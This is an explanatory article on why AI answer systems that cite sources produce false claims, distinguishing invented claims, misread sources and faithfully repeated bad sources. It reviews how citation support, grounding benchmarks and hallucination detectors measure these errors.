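# Why AI answers with sources are wrong: invented claims, misread sources and bad sources repeated

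## How an answer system writes an answer, and three ways it goes wrong

An answer system is software that retrieves documents for a question and has a language model write an answer from them, usually with links to its sources. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results, are one example. More than a billion people were using them by March 2025, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). Chatbots with web access and research agents use the same method, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Without retrieval, a model can use only its memory, which is what it learned in training and can state without looking anything up (also called parametric knowledge). That memory has gaps and goes out of date, and retrieving current pages fills some of the gaps.

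The answers are still sometimes false, and the errors can have different causes. The model may have invented the claim, garbled a page that had the facts right, or accurately copied a page that was wrong. In each case the reader sees a confidently worded sentence with a link after it, so telling the errors apart means going through the system step by step.

In this invented example, a bridge opened in 1978. Page A wrongly gives the opening year as 1987. Page B correctly gives 1972 as the year the council approved construction. Someone asks an answer system when the bridge opened.

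### From the question to the links

The system may search for different words from the ones the user typed. In its guide for website owners, Google describes a "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related searches and runs them at once. A question about fixing a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. For the bridge, the searches might include "bridge opening date" and "bridge construction history". This step produces no claims, so it can't produce a false one, but it can bring in pages that don't help answer the question. The construction search brings in page B, which has nothing about the opening.

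Next, the system runs the search. Google's AI features use the same index and ranking systems as its ordinary search, so a page that Google has not indexed cannot turn up. Suppose the one website with the right year, 1978, blocks Google's crawler. The model then never receives that year, and page A is the only candidate page that gives an opening year. If the answer repeats page A's mistake, the error started in the search, before the model began writing.

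The system keeps only some of the pages it retrieves, and it may keep only a passage or two from each. This can remove context the model needs. Suppose page B reads, "The council approved construction after a long debate. That was in 1972." If the system keeps only the second sentence, the model has to guess what happened in 1972.

Next the system assembles the text for the model: the question, some instructions, and the selected passages, which are called the retrieved context. This context can differ a good deal from the pages a reader can later open, because a long article may contribute only two sentences. The model also has access to model memory, and *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026), a paper on keeping models to their context, notes that this memory may conflict with the retrieved context.

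The model now writes the answer piece by piece, and nothing in the basic process limits it to the passages. It can attach page B's 1972 to the wrong event or give a year that is on neither page. It can also produce the correct year, 1978, from its training.

The links come last, and choosing them is a separate step. Google describes them as links to pages that support the information in the response. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* covers how it picks those pages and checks responses and links for accuracy. In AI Mode, Google's more conversational search feature, the models keep looking for supporting pages while they generate the response, as Google explained in 2025. An answer system can therefore cite a page for a sentence without having relied on that page to write it. A link can also be wrong, as when an answer of "1987" carries a link to page B.

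Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems*, write much of this sequence in symbols. In slightly simplified form, the user's query *q* becomes a refined query *q′*. The retriever returns references *R′*, and the system keeps a subset *R*. It combines *q′* and *R* into a prompt *P*, from which the model writes a draft answer *A*. A correction step then uses *q′* and *R* to revise *A*.

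The last step has no access to the bridge itself. A correction step that compares the draft only with *R* can catch "1983", because no passage in *R* has that year. It cannot catch "1987", and it might well remove a correct "1978". Some of the methods that Zhao and colleagues review fetch new evidence at this point, which helps if the new evidence is better than the old.

### Support and truth

A source supports a claim if someone reading the source would agree that the claim is in it, whether or not the claim is true. Faithfulness is the degree to which an answer's sources support its claims, while factual accuracy is the degree to which those claims are true.

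Both are easiest to judge one atomic claim at a time, an atomic claim being a single factual statement that someone can check alone. "The bridge, which the council approved in 1972, opened in 1987" contains two of them. The pages support both, and only the one about the approval is true. The sentence is therefore perfectly faithful and half accurate. (Scoring support across thousands of answers takes more machinery than this.)

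Any atomic claim falls into one of four cells:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "The council approved construction in 1972." Page B has this. | "The bridge opened in 1987." Page A has this. |
| Unsupported | "The bridge opened in 1978." Neither page has this; the model recalled it from training. | "The bridge opened in 1972." "The bridge opened in 1983." Neither page has either of these. |

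The date "1978" is an unusual case because it is true but unsupported. A reader who only wanted the year gets the right one, so the answer shouldn't be counted as false. The fault is in the sourcing, since a link implies that the reader can check the date. If the link goes to page A, the reader finds 1987 and has to decide which year to believe. If it goes to page B, the reader finds no opening date at all.

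This fault matters because "1978" and "1983" both fail a source check in the same way. The model remembered one correctly and guessed the other wrongly, but only someone who already knows about the bridge can tell which is which. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of model errors, raises a related concern about true statements that nothing in the training data implies. The model got those right by luck, which the survey treats as a reliability problem even though the output looks fine.

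Google and Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), also distinguish between whether a statement is supported by sources and whether it is true. For AI Mode, Google described training that rewards the model for statements that are likely to be accurate and "also backed up by inputs". The CMA has set rules for how Google treats publishers' content. Its *Publisher CR Notice* requires Google to explain how it meets its duty to attribute content, and to explain separately how it ensures and measures factuality.

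### Confabulation, misreading and faithful repetition

The false half of the table has two cells, but there are three errors to fit into it.

A confabulation is a false claim that appears in no source available to the system, such as "1983". A misreading is a false claim that distorts something in a source. "1972" is a misreading because page B gives it as the year of the approval, while the answer gives it as the year of the opening. A faithful repetition is a false claim that the answer reports correctly from a source, such as "1987".

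Of the three errors, only faithful repetition produces false claims that the source supports. Confabulation and misreading both produce unsupported false claims, so a test of support fails both "1972" and "1983" without showing that the first is a distortion of page B and the second has no source. A fact-check fails all three errors and doesn't separate them either. To tell them apart, somebody has to compare the false claim with the text the model had and look for something it might be a distortion of. Even then, the result is only evidence, because the model could have guessed 1972 without page B, and a year like 1983 could come from mixing up several dates.

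A claim can look invented if an auditor doesn't check every source that was available to the system. Suppose an answer gives the year "1987" and links to page B, which doesn't mention it. An auditor who opens only that page may well record the year as invented, when the system had repeated it accurately from page A, which it had also retrieved, and linked to the wrong page.

Google's list of limitations for AI Mode includes all three errors, though not under these names. AI Mode may in rare cases "confidently present information that is inaccurate", which is the only one of the three that Google calls hallucination. It may also misinterpret web content or miss context, and it may give odd responses to unusual searches because it reflects what is on the web. In the same document, Google says AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate the way other chatbots might, since Google designed them to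 show only information that high-quality web results support. This is a claim about the design, and the document gives no error rates. Even taken at face value, the claim is mostly that web results support the answer. How well the design protects against page A depends on whether the ranking system can identify it as a bad page.

### Where the terms come from

The distinction is older than answer systems. It comes from research on automatic summarization, where the obvious worry is that a program's summary will depart from the document it condenses. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) addressed what it called the faithfulness problem in machine-written summaries. The terms that lasted come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020).

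Researchers took 500 BBC articles and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from different systems and one by the journalist. Three annotators per summary marked anything that the article did not support. The researchers called an error an intrinsic hallucination if it misrepresented material in the article, and an extrinsic hallucination if it added material that the article did not contain. One article was about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London and mentioned Sadiq Khan as a likely rival. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic hallucination because it wrongly combines details that are all in the article. Another system called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because the name Nigel does not appear in the article.

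By this standard, between 73 and 79 percent of the summaries from these systems, now long obsolete, contained a hallucination. So did 77 percent of the journalists' own sentences, which were written as introductions and often held true details that the rest of the article didn't repeat. By contrast, over 90 percent of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. A few were right, such as a summary that dated the election to 2016 when the article gave no year. Maynez and colleagues called these factual hallucinations. They thought such additions acceptable where they made a better summary, and reported that researchers had no consensus on the point.

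Intrinsic hallucination roughly corresponds to misreading and extrinsic hallucination to confabulation, but the match isn't exact because both of the older terms can cover true statements. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them, "President Obama" counts as an intrinsic hallucination even though it was correct.

The scheme has no category for faithful repetition of a bad source. The annotators checked the truth of only the summaries with hallucinations, and assumed that those matching their articles were true. That is reasonable for BBC articles, but on the open web a source can be wrong, as page A is, and a summary that matches it will repeat the error.

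Papers have since used these words in different ways. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking methods, stays close to the older sense, in which an extrinsic hallucination is information that the provided evidence cannot verify. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with training data or reality. A "1978" recalled from training is therefore extrinsic only under the older definition.

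The meaning of "hallucination" has broadened further. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any output that appears credible but is factually incorrect or unfaithful to its context. Its 11 types include contradicting the input, adding baseless information, leaving out details and getting the requested format wrong. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, instructs annotators to mark a misunderstood question as a faithfulness hallucination and a cautious answer as no hallucination, so "possibly 1983" would presumably not count as a hallucination.

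The number of hallucinations depends on the definition. Take the four answers about the opening year: 1987, 1972, 1983 and 1978. If a hallucination is any claim the sources don't support, then 1972, 1983 and 1978 are hallucinations. If it is any false claim, then 1987, 1972 and 1983 are. Xu and colleagues' definition includes both unsupported and false claims, so all four count. If the word covers only claims that the model made up, only one does.

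## How support for a claim is measured

Counting unsupported claims requires a test for support that different people will apply in the same way. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), which later work builds on. A sentence *s* passes the test for a source text *P* if an ordinary listener would agree with the statement "According to *P*, *s*."

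With page A from the bridge example as the source, the false opening year, 1987, passes this test and the true one, 1978, fails.

Many sentences need some rewriting before anyone can test them. Suppose a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system answers "He was 25 years old." The annotator has to test the claim that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source with his birth date and the album's release date is enough, since the reader can work out his age from them. Support is harder to judge when a source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. To accept that claim, the annotator must add the times and also know that those three films are the trilogy.

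Rashkin and colleagues had annotators first read the answer without the source and judge whether they could understand it. Hiding the source kept them from unconsciously using it to fill the gaps in a vague sentence. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information in the answer. An answer failed if it had a slightly altered detail, missing context or misleading wording.

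Rashkin and colleagues deliberately excluded truth from the test because they wanted to avoid absolute judgments about facts, and they left the quality of the source to separate measures. Excluding truth is also practical, because deciding whether a claim is true is difficult for all but the simplest claims, while checking it against a page requires only the page. This approach is sensible as long as somebody does measure the quality of the sources.

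### Citation recall and citation precision

An answer usually has several sentences and several links, so the verdicts have to add up to a score. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements about the world

citation precision = citations that help support their statement ÷ all citations

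One method is to treat each sentence as one statement. Every statement about the world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Questions to the user and remarks about the AI system itself don't count.

A citation counts if it supports the whole sentence. A citation that supports only part of the sentence counts only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single citation does. For example, a sentence might say that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol. If one cited page supports the first benefit and another supports the second, both citations count. If a third cited page supports both benefits, only that citation counts.

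Recall and precision are each easy to inflate on their own. An answer that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. An answer with one well-sourced sentence and ten with no links would have perfect precision but low recall. Liu and colleagues therefore also report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only when both are high.

To see the arithmetic, add a page C to the bridge example. It gives the length of the bridge as 300 metres and doesn't mention a ferry. The system writes four sentences with five citations:

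| Sentence | Pages cited | Do they support it? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved construction in 1972. | B | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The bridge opened in 1987. | A and B | Yes, because of A | 1 of 2 |
| It is 300 metres long. | C | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It replaced a ferry. | C | No | 0 of 1 |

Three of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 3/4 = 0.75. Three of the five citations help, so precision is 3/5 = 0.6. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 ÷ (0.75 + 0.6), or about 0.67. The false opening date counts towards these scores as much as the true approval date does.

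Liu and colleagues relied on human annotators, who needed about four minutes per answer. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that computes similar scores automatically. It uses an entailment model, a program trained to judge whether one text implies another. The function φ(*text*, *s*) equals 1 if the model finds that the text implies sentence *s*, and 0 if it doesn't. *C* is all the passages cited for *s*, joined together.

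- The sentence has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1.
- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In other words, it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations manage without it.
- A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant.

For the opening date, page B is irrelevant because page A is enough. The bridge answer again gets 0.75 and 0.6.

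Copying a source is an easy way to score well on both measures. When Gao and colleagues used the top retrieved passage as the whole answer and cited it, the citation scores were almost perfect. ALCE therefore scores fluency and correctness as well. Liu and colleagues found a milder version of this in the four early-2023 products they tested. Bing Chat had the highest citation precision and the lowest ratings for usefulness, and its wording was the closest to its sources. When asked what drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, which were supported but didn't answer the question.

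### The steps of an automatic check

Researchers have moved from checking sentences towards checking atomic claims, and from using entailment models towards using language models as judges, according to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025). Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) built a pipeline of this kind for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*.

First, a language model splits each overview into single facts, replaces pronouns with names, and drops headings and repetitions. Without splitting, a sentence with one supported claim and one unsupported claim would fail as a whole. But splitting also loses material. Two annotators checked 1,379 claims from 100 overviews and found only 24 faulty ones, but the model had left out 273 facts, roughly one in six, which were therefore never checked for support. *ALiiCE* (2024), another claim-level method, splits sentences by their grammatical structure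 and scores each claim's citations separately.

Studies also differ in how much of a source they check a claim against. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery downloaded the cited pages, removed menus and other clutter, and compared each claim with the full text of every page cited in the overview. Webb (2026) reports in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that the AI company Oumi checked claims against only the text fragments that Google's links pointed to, along with page titles and addresses. If the support for a claim comes two paragraphs after the fragment, the claim would pass the first check but could fail the second.

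Neither team had access to the text the systems had retrieved, so both measured support from the cited pages. Webb acknowledges that the overviews may draw on other parts of those pages, or on sources they don't cite. Pages also change, so a weather forecast that matched its source when the system wrote it can look wrong a few hours later. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery did not collect text from social media or YouTube, so a claim that only a video supports would look unsupported.

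An entailment model or a similar specialised detector can then compare the claim with the evidence. For example, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), from the AI company Vectara, gives a score from 0 for hallucination to 1 for consistency. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives 0.5 as the recommended cut-off. A general language model can make the comparison instead, given instructions and a few worked examples. It can also return the passage it relied on and a more detailed label, which makes its results easier to check.

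The last step, aggregation, has a large effect on the final score. An answer with three supported claims out of four scores 75 percent if claims are scored separately, and zero if every claim must be supported. In the audit by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 89 percent of claims had support, but only 42 percent of overviews had support for every claim. Overviews averaged about 13 claims. If unsupported claims were spread at random, only about 22 percent of overviews of that length would be fully supported (0.89 to the power of 13). The actual share is higher, presumably because some overviews are short and unsupported claims cluster in others.

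### Five labels instead of two

"Unsupported" can mean that a page contradicts the claim or that no page mentions it, and these suggest different mistakes. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery use five labels, counting the first two as consistent with the sources and the other three as inconsistent. The last column below is an addition to their scheme and relates claims that turn out to be false to the three errors defined earlier.

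| Label | Meaning | Example from the audit | Likely error if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | Faithful repetition |
| Vague | The pages support it only loosely or by inference | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | Misreading or faithful repetition |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film, though one page dates it to 2023 | Faithful repetition of the wrong page |
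| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon, though the pages describe a flyby | Misreading |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses the claim | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | Confabulation, or repetition of an uncited page |

The labels match errors only loosely. Suppose an answer gives the correct opening year, 1978, and cites page A. The label is Incorrect because page A gives 1987. An invented year, 1983, is also Incorrect if the answer cites page A, but the same invented year is Omitted if the answer cites only page B, which has no opening date.

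A claim labeled Vague can still be a misreading. The scheme counts the Oscars claim as consistent, but the only source that mentioned 10:30 p.m. was about the 2025 ceremony. If the 2026 ceremony ended at another time, the overview gave the wrong year's time, an error similar to giving 1972, the year the bridge was approved, as the year it opened.

Other label sets make similar distinctions. AttrScore, as described in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025), separates claims that contradict the source from "extrapolatory" claims, which go beyond it. Oumi's judge has labels such as "inferred", "embellishment" and "common knowledge". The "common knowledge" label is useful for claims that have no source but that nobody would call invented.

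### Whether the judges agree with people

An automatic score is only as reliable as the judge that produces it, and human judges sometimes disagree. Liu and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 250 answers and found that pairs of annotators agreed more than 82 percent of the time.

Raw agreement can mislead, because two judges who pass almost everything will often agree by chance. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Gao and colleagues compared ALCE's judge with people and got a kappa of 0.70 for citation recall and 0.53 for precision. The judge's accuracy was 85 percent for recall and 78 percent for precision. Precision scored lower partly because the judge, an entailment model, couldn't detect partial support. *ALiiCE*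 reports kappas of 0.71 and 0.62 for its own comparison.

The figures for the five-label judge look much better. Two annotators rechecked 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and after settling their differences agreed with 98, including all those in the three failing labels. But with only 20 verdicts per label, the true error rate for each of those three could still be about 14 percent. The annotators also worked from the references that the pipeline had matched to each claim, so they tested the judging more than the search for evidence. Oumi's check was smaller, covering 25 overviews, with no false positives and about 3 percent false negatives.

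Agreement is much lower for whole answers about long documents, which is the task in some of the best-known benchmarks.

### Grounding benchmarks and their scores

A grounding benchmark gives a model a document and checks whether the document supports everything in the model's response. The model doesn't search for sources, so there is no doubt about what text it had. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, has 1,719 examples from fields such as medicine, law and finance. The model may use only the document provided, which can be up to 32,000 tokens (word pieces) long, and a response fails if it contains one unsupported claim.

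A model could avoid errors by writing almost nothing, so evasive responses also fail. One example is a summary of wind power's advantages and disadvantages that describes it only as renewable and clean but with "some challenges too". This fails because the user learns almost nothing from it, even though the document supports every word.

The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports an early top score of 83.6 percent on the benchmark, for Gemini 2.0 Flash. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version in December 2025, when the top score was 74.2 percent. The questions were the same and models had not become less faithful, but Google had replaced the three judge models with two newer ones and revised their instructions, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

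The new leaderboard also has a search test, in which models look up answers to short factual questions and a judge compares the results with known answers. Selected scores from December 2025, for models that newer ones have since replaced, show how differently the two tests can rank them:

| Model | Grounding (%) | Search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 |
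| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 62.4 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 74.8 |

Of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on grounding and thirteenth on search, while OpenAI's o3 ranked second to last on grounding and fourth on search. This isn't a pure comparison of support with truth, because one task also requires long responses and the other short answers. Still, a buyer who chose a model by its rank on one task could get a model that does badly on the other.

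The judge models are the weak point of this measurement. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 responses, of which human raters had passed about 79 percent. The two they chose, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, agreed with the raters 76 and 72 percent of the time. A judge that passed every response would have agreed about 79 percent of the time but never caught an ungrounded one. The researchers sensibly chose their judges by a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight, and both models scored about 65 out of 100 on it.

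Based on the published rates, GPT-5 failed 46 of the 68 responses that people had failed, but also 69 of the 252 that people had passed. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 33 of the first group and 42 of the second. Kappa is about 0.3 for each judge, less than half of ALCE's figure for single sentences. The two judges' average score on this test set would have been 70 percent, compared with 79 percent from people. The leaderboard's scores may therefore be too low, and a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

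Language models also tend to favour their own output, so the benchmark averages scores from judges made by two companies, Google and OpenAI. This may not remove the bias, since the four models with the highest grounding scores all come from those companies.

Vectara runs the other well-known leaderboard. Models summarise documents, a detector checks each summary, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail. Vectara has used HHEM as the detector since 2023. The leaderboard also reports how often a model produced a summary at all, because a model that refused the difficult documents could otherwise look unusually faithful. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, discusses the limits of such detectors and introduces FaithJudge, a language-model judge that uses human-labelled examples of hallucinations.

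### Copied errors pass and remembered facts fail

Better judges would make all these scores more reliable, but even a perfect judge of support would still count the sentence with the wrong year, 1987, as supported. If the four-sentence answer gave the correct year, 1978, and kept the same citations, neither page A nor page B would support that sentence. Recall would fall from 0.75 to 0.5 and precision from 0.6 to 0.4, although the answer would be more accurate.

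Real models also give correct answers that their citations don't support. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer everyday "explain like I'm five" questions from memory, then attached the best-matching passages. It scored 18.6 for correctness and 15.5 for citation recall, compared with 12.0 and 51.1 when it worked from retrieved passages. Some of its correct statements resembled nothing in the retrieved passages, so there was no good passage to cite. Webb reports that in Oumi's test of AI Overviews, just over half answered the question correctly but included at least one unsupported claim, which was sometimes an additional detail rather than the answer itself.

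Grounding benchmarks score a response against the document the model was given, even if that document is wrong. If a document in the FACTS benchmark contained a wrong date, a model that copied it could get full marks, while the whole response would fail if the model gave the right date from memory.

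## The view that the model invents what no source says

Grounding benchmarks give the model a document to answer from, and in December 2025 the best model failed about a quarter of the examples. Even if the judges were too strict, results like this suggest that the model that writes the answer causes much of the problem. Finding better documents won't stop a model from adding its own claims if it already does so when given a good one.

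Several groups of researchers hold parts of this view. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that "open-book QA", the task of answering questions with documents at hand, "cannot be solved by improving retrieval alone". *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) traces errors to the model's stored knowledge overriding accurate text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) warns that "Search (and reasoning) are not panaceas". None of these papers compares how often models invent claims, misread sources and repeat bad sources, so calling invention the main problem goes further than they do.

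### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to produce text resembling a huge collection of documents. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. Birthdays don't, so having seen a thousand other people's birthdays doesn't help with this one. Kalai and colleagues prove a link between writing and a simpler task, telling valid statements from random errors. Leaving out two correction terms that are often small, it is:

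rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of errors in telling valid from invalid

For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, because that share indicates how many facts never appeared at all. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Invention still isn't inevitable, because a program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything.

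Later training could teach a model to reply that way, but the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right is then worth

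*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*.

Suppose the retrieved pages have no opening date for the bridge, and the model's best guess, 1983, has a 20 percent chance of being right. Under ordinary scoring, the guess scores an average of 0.2 points and "I don't know" scores zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so the guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and the model scores higher by declining to answer. Retrieval helps when it finds the date, but Kalai and colleagues write that ordinary scoring "still rewards guessing whenever search fails to yield a confident answer".

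This is an argument about incentives, and the paper doesn't test whether changing the scoring changes how often models invent claims. Joren and colleagues ran a small experiment that bears on it. They further trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 questions with their correct answers, then tested it with retrieved documents on Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Correct answers rose from 28.8 to 31.4 percent, but refusals fell from 11.8 percent to zero and wrong answers rose from 59.4 to 68.6 percent. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would have shown an improvement. Replacing a fifth of the training answers with "I don't know" barely helped. The model still declined only 1 or 2 percent of the time, and it gave fewer correct answers than before any of this training.

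### When the documents lack the answer

In their main experiment, Joren and colleagues tested whether wrong answers arise because models fail to use the retrieved context or because the context doesn't contain the answer. They call a context sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. That answer can be false, and nobody needs to know the correct one to apply the definition. Page A is therefore sufficient even though it wrongly says the bridge opened in 1987, while Page B is insufficient because it has only the date of the council's approval.

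People first labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, agreed with 93 percent of their labels, so the researchers used it to label about 1,450 more questions from three public datasets. A language model then graded each answer as correct, an abstention or a hallucination, a label that here covers every wrong answer. These are the results for the 115 pairs that people had labelled, in percent:

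| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
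| Gemma 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

All five models gave wrong answers more often when the context was insufficient, though the rise was less than three percentage points for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The samples are small (63 questions with sufficient context and 52 without), and newer models have replaced all five. On these questions, the most common response to missing information was to decline to answer, but on the larger datasets wrong answers often outnumbered refusals, especially when questions required several steps.

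Adding documents also made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 percent of questions without retrieval and 52 percent with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 percent to 18.6 percent. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may raise a model's confidence. Part of the drop is appropriate, because a model that now has the answer should stop declining. The harm comes from wrong answers to questions that the documents don't settle. Zhao and colleagues' survey describes the same failure, in which relevant but incomplete references lead a model to write things nobody can verify.

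Wrong answers given with sufficient context are harder to interpret. Joren and colleagues found that in some cases the source disagreed with the answer key, and in others the model failed to combine facts that were all in the context. In many cases they couldn't determine the cause. These answers show that better retrieval isn't enough, but not that the model invented them. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark on documents that change over time, supports the same limited conclusion. Supplying the correct document fixed 37.0 percent of the items, but 29.2 percent stayed wrong, which the researchers attribute to limits in the model's reasoning.

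### Memory against the page

Researchers have looked inside the model as it writes to see whether memory is overriding a document. At each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier text, and a feed-forward network adds information that the model largely learned in training. Both add their output to a running total, from which the model eventually produces the next token.

Sun and colleagues devised a score for each contribution and tested both scores on Llama 2 7B, using RAGTruth, a dataset of responses in which people had marked the hallucinations. For the external context score, they take the 10 percent of context tokens that an attention head attends to most and measure how similar the model's internal representation of them is to that of the token it is writing. For the parametric knowledge score, they convert the model's state before and after a feed-forward network into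 next-token probabilities and measure how much the two sets differ.

In responses with hallucinations, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads had lower context scores on average, and the later feed-forward networks had higher knowledge scores. The heads most closely linked to hallucination tended to be "copying heads", which carry tokens forward from the context. Sun and colleagues found that disrupting the copying heads, or amplifying the feed-forward networks linked to hallucination, disturbed truthful responses more than doing the same to other parts of the model. They also found that the heads usually attended to the right text, but that the model lost the information later, while writing. Some apparent inventions may therefore begin with a page the model read correctly.

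Their detector, ReDeEP, adds up the knowledge scores of the selected networks and subtracts the context scores of the selected heads, with a weight on each:

hallucination score = α × (knowledge scores) − β × (context scores)

The usual measure for such detectors is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On RAGTruth, ReDeEP's AUC was 0.73 to 0.75 for Llama 2 7B and about 0.82 for Llama 2 13B.

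Much of that success may have come from a shortcut. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) points out that RAGTruth mixes three tasks. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86 percent of its responses when turning structured data into text, compared with 52 percent for question answering and 46 percent for summaries. A rule that flagged every data-to-text response and nothing else got an AUC of 0.71, almost as good as ReDeEP. Within single tasks, ReDeEP got 0.64 for questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40, worse than chance, for data-to-text. When Dubanowska and colleagues moved it to another dataset, SQuAD, it got 0.52.

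Long documents are also a problem for ReDeEP, because its memory use grows with the square of the text's length. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a test in which some responses got only a default score of 0.5.

The mechanism could be real even if the detector is poor, and the experiments that interfered with the model are separate evidence for it. But the comparison of attention heads also used RAGTruth's training data with all tasks combined, so it may partly reflect differences between tasks.

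In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that heavy use of memory is a bad sign. They had two Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents and examined each model as it wrote the number of the source it was citing. Feed-forward activity was stronger for correct citations than for wrong ones. They think stored knowledge can corroborate what the model reads.

This finding need not contradict Sun and colleagues, because a wrong citation isn't the same as an invented claim. In one example from Dassen and colleagues, the answer correctly gives a dose of 100 mg but cites a document that gives 10 mg. Their detector reached an AUC of 0.74 for the larger model, and only about a third of the citations it flagged were wrong. Still, the finding makes it hard to treat strong memory activity alone as a sign of invention.

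Tests of behaviour also show influence in both directions. In *MemoReason* (2026), models were slightly more likely to answer without enough evidence when a document contained real facts than when it contained fictitious ones. Memory filling the gaps would produce this pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant. *InterpDetect* (2025) notes the opposite bias, in which models lean on retrieved text even when their memory has something to add. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of scientific questions, retrieval turned an average of 6.7 percent of the models' correct answers from memory into wrong ones. Simply suppressing memory would also lose some correct answers.

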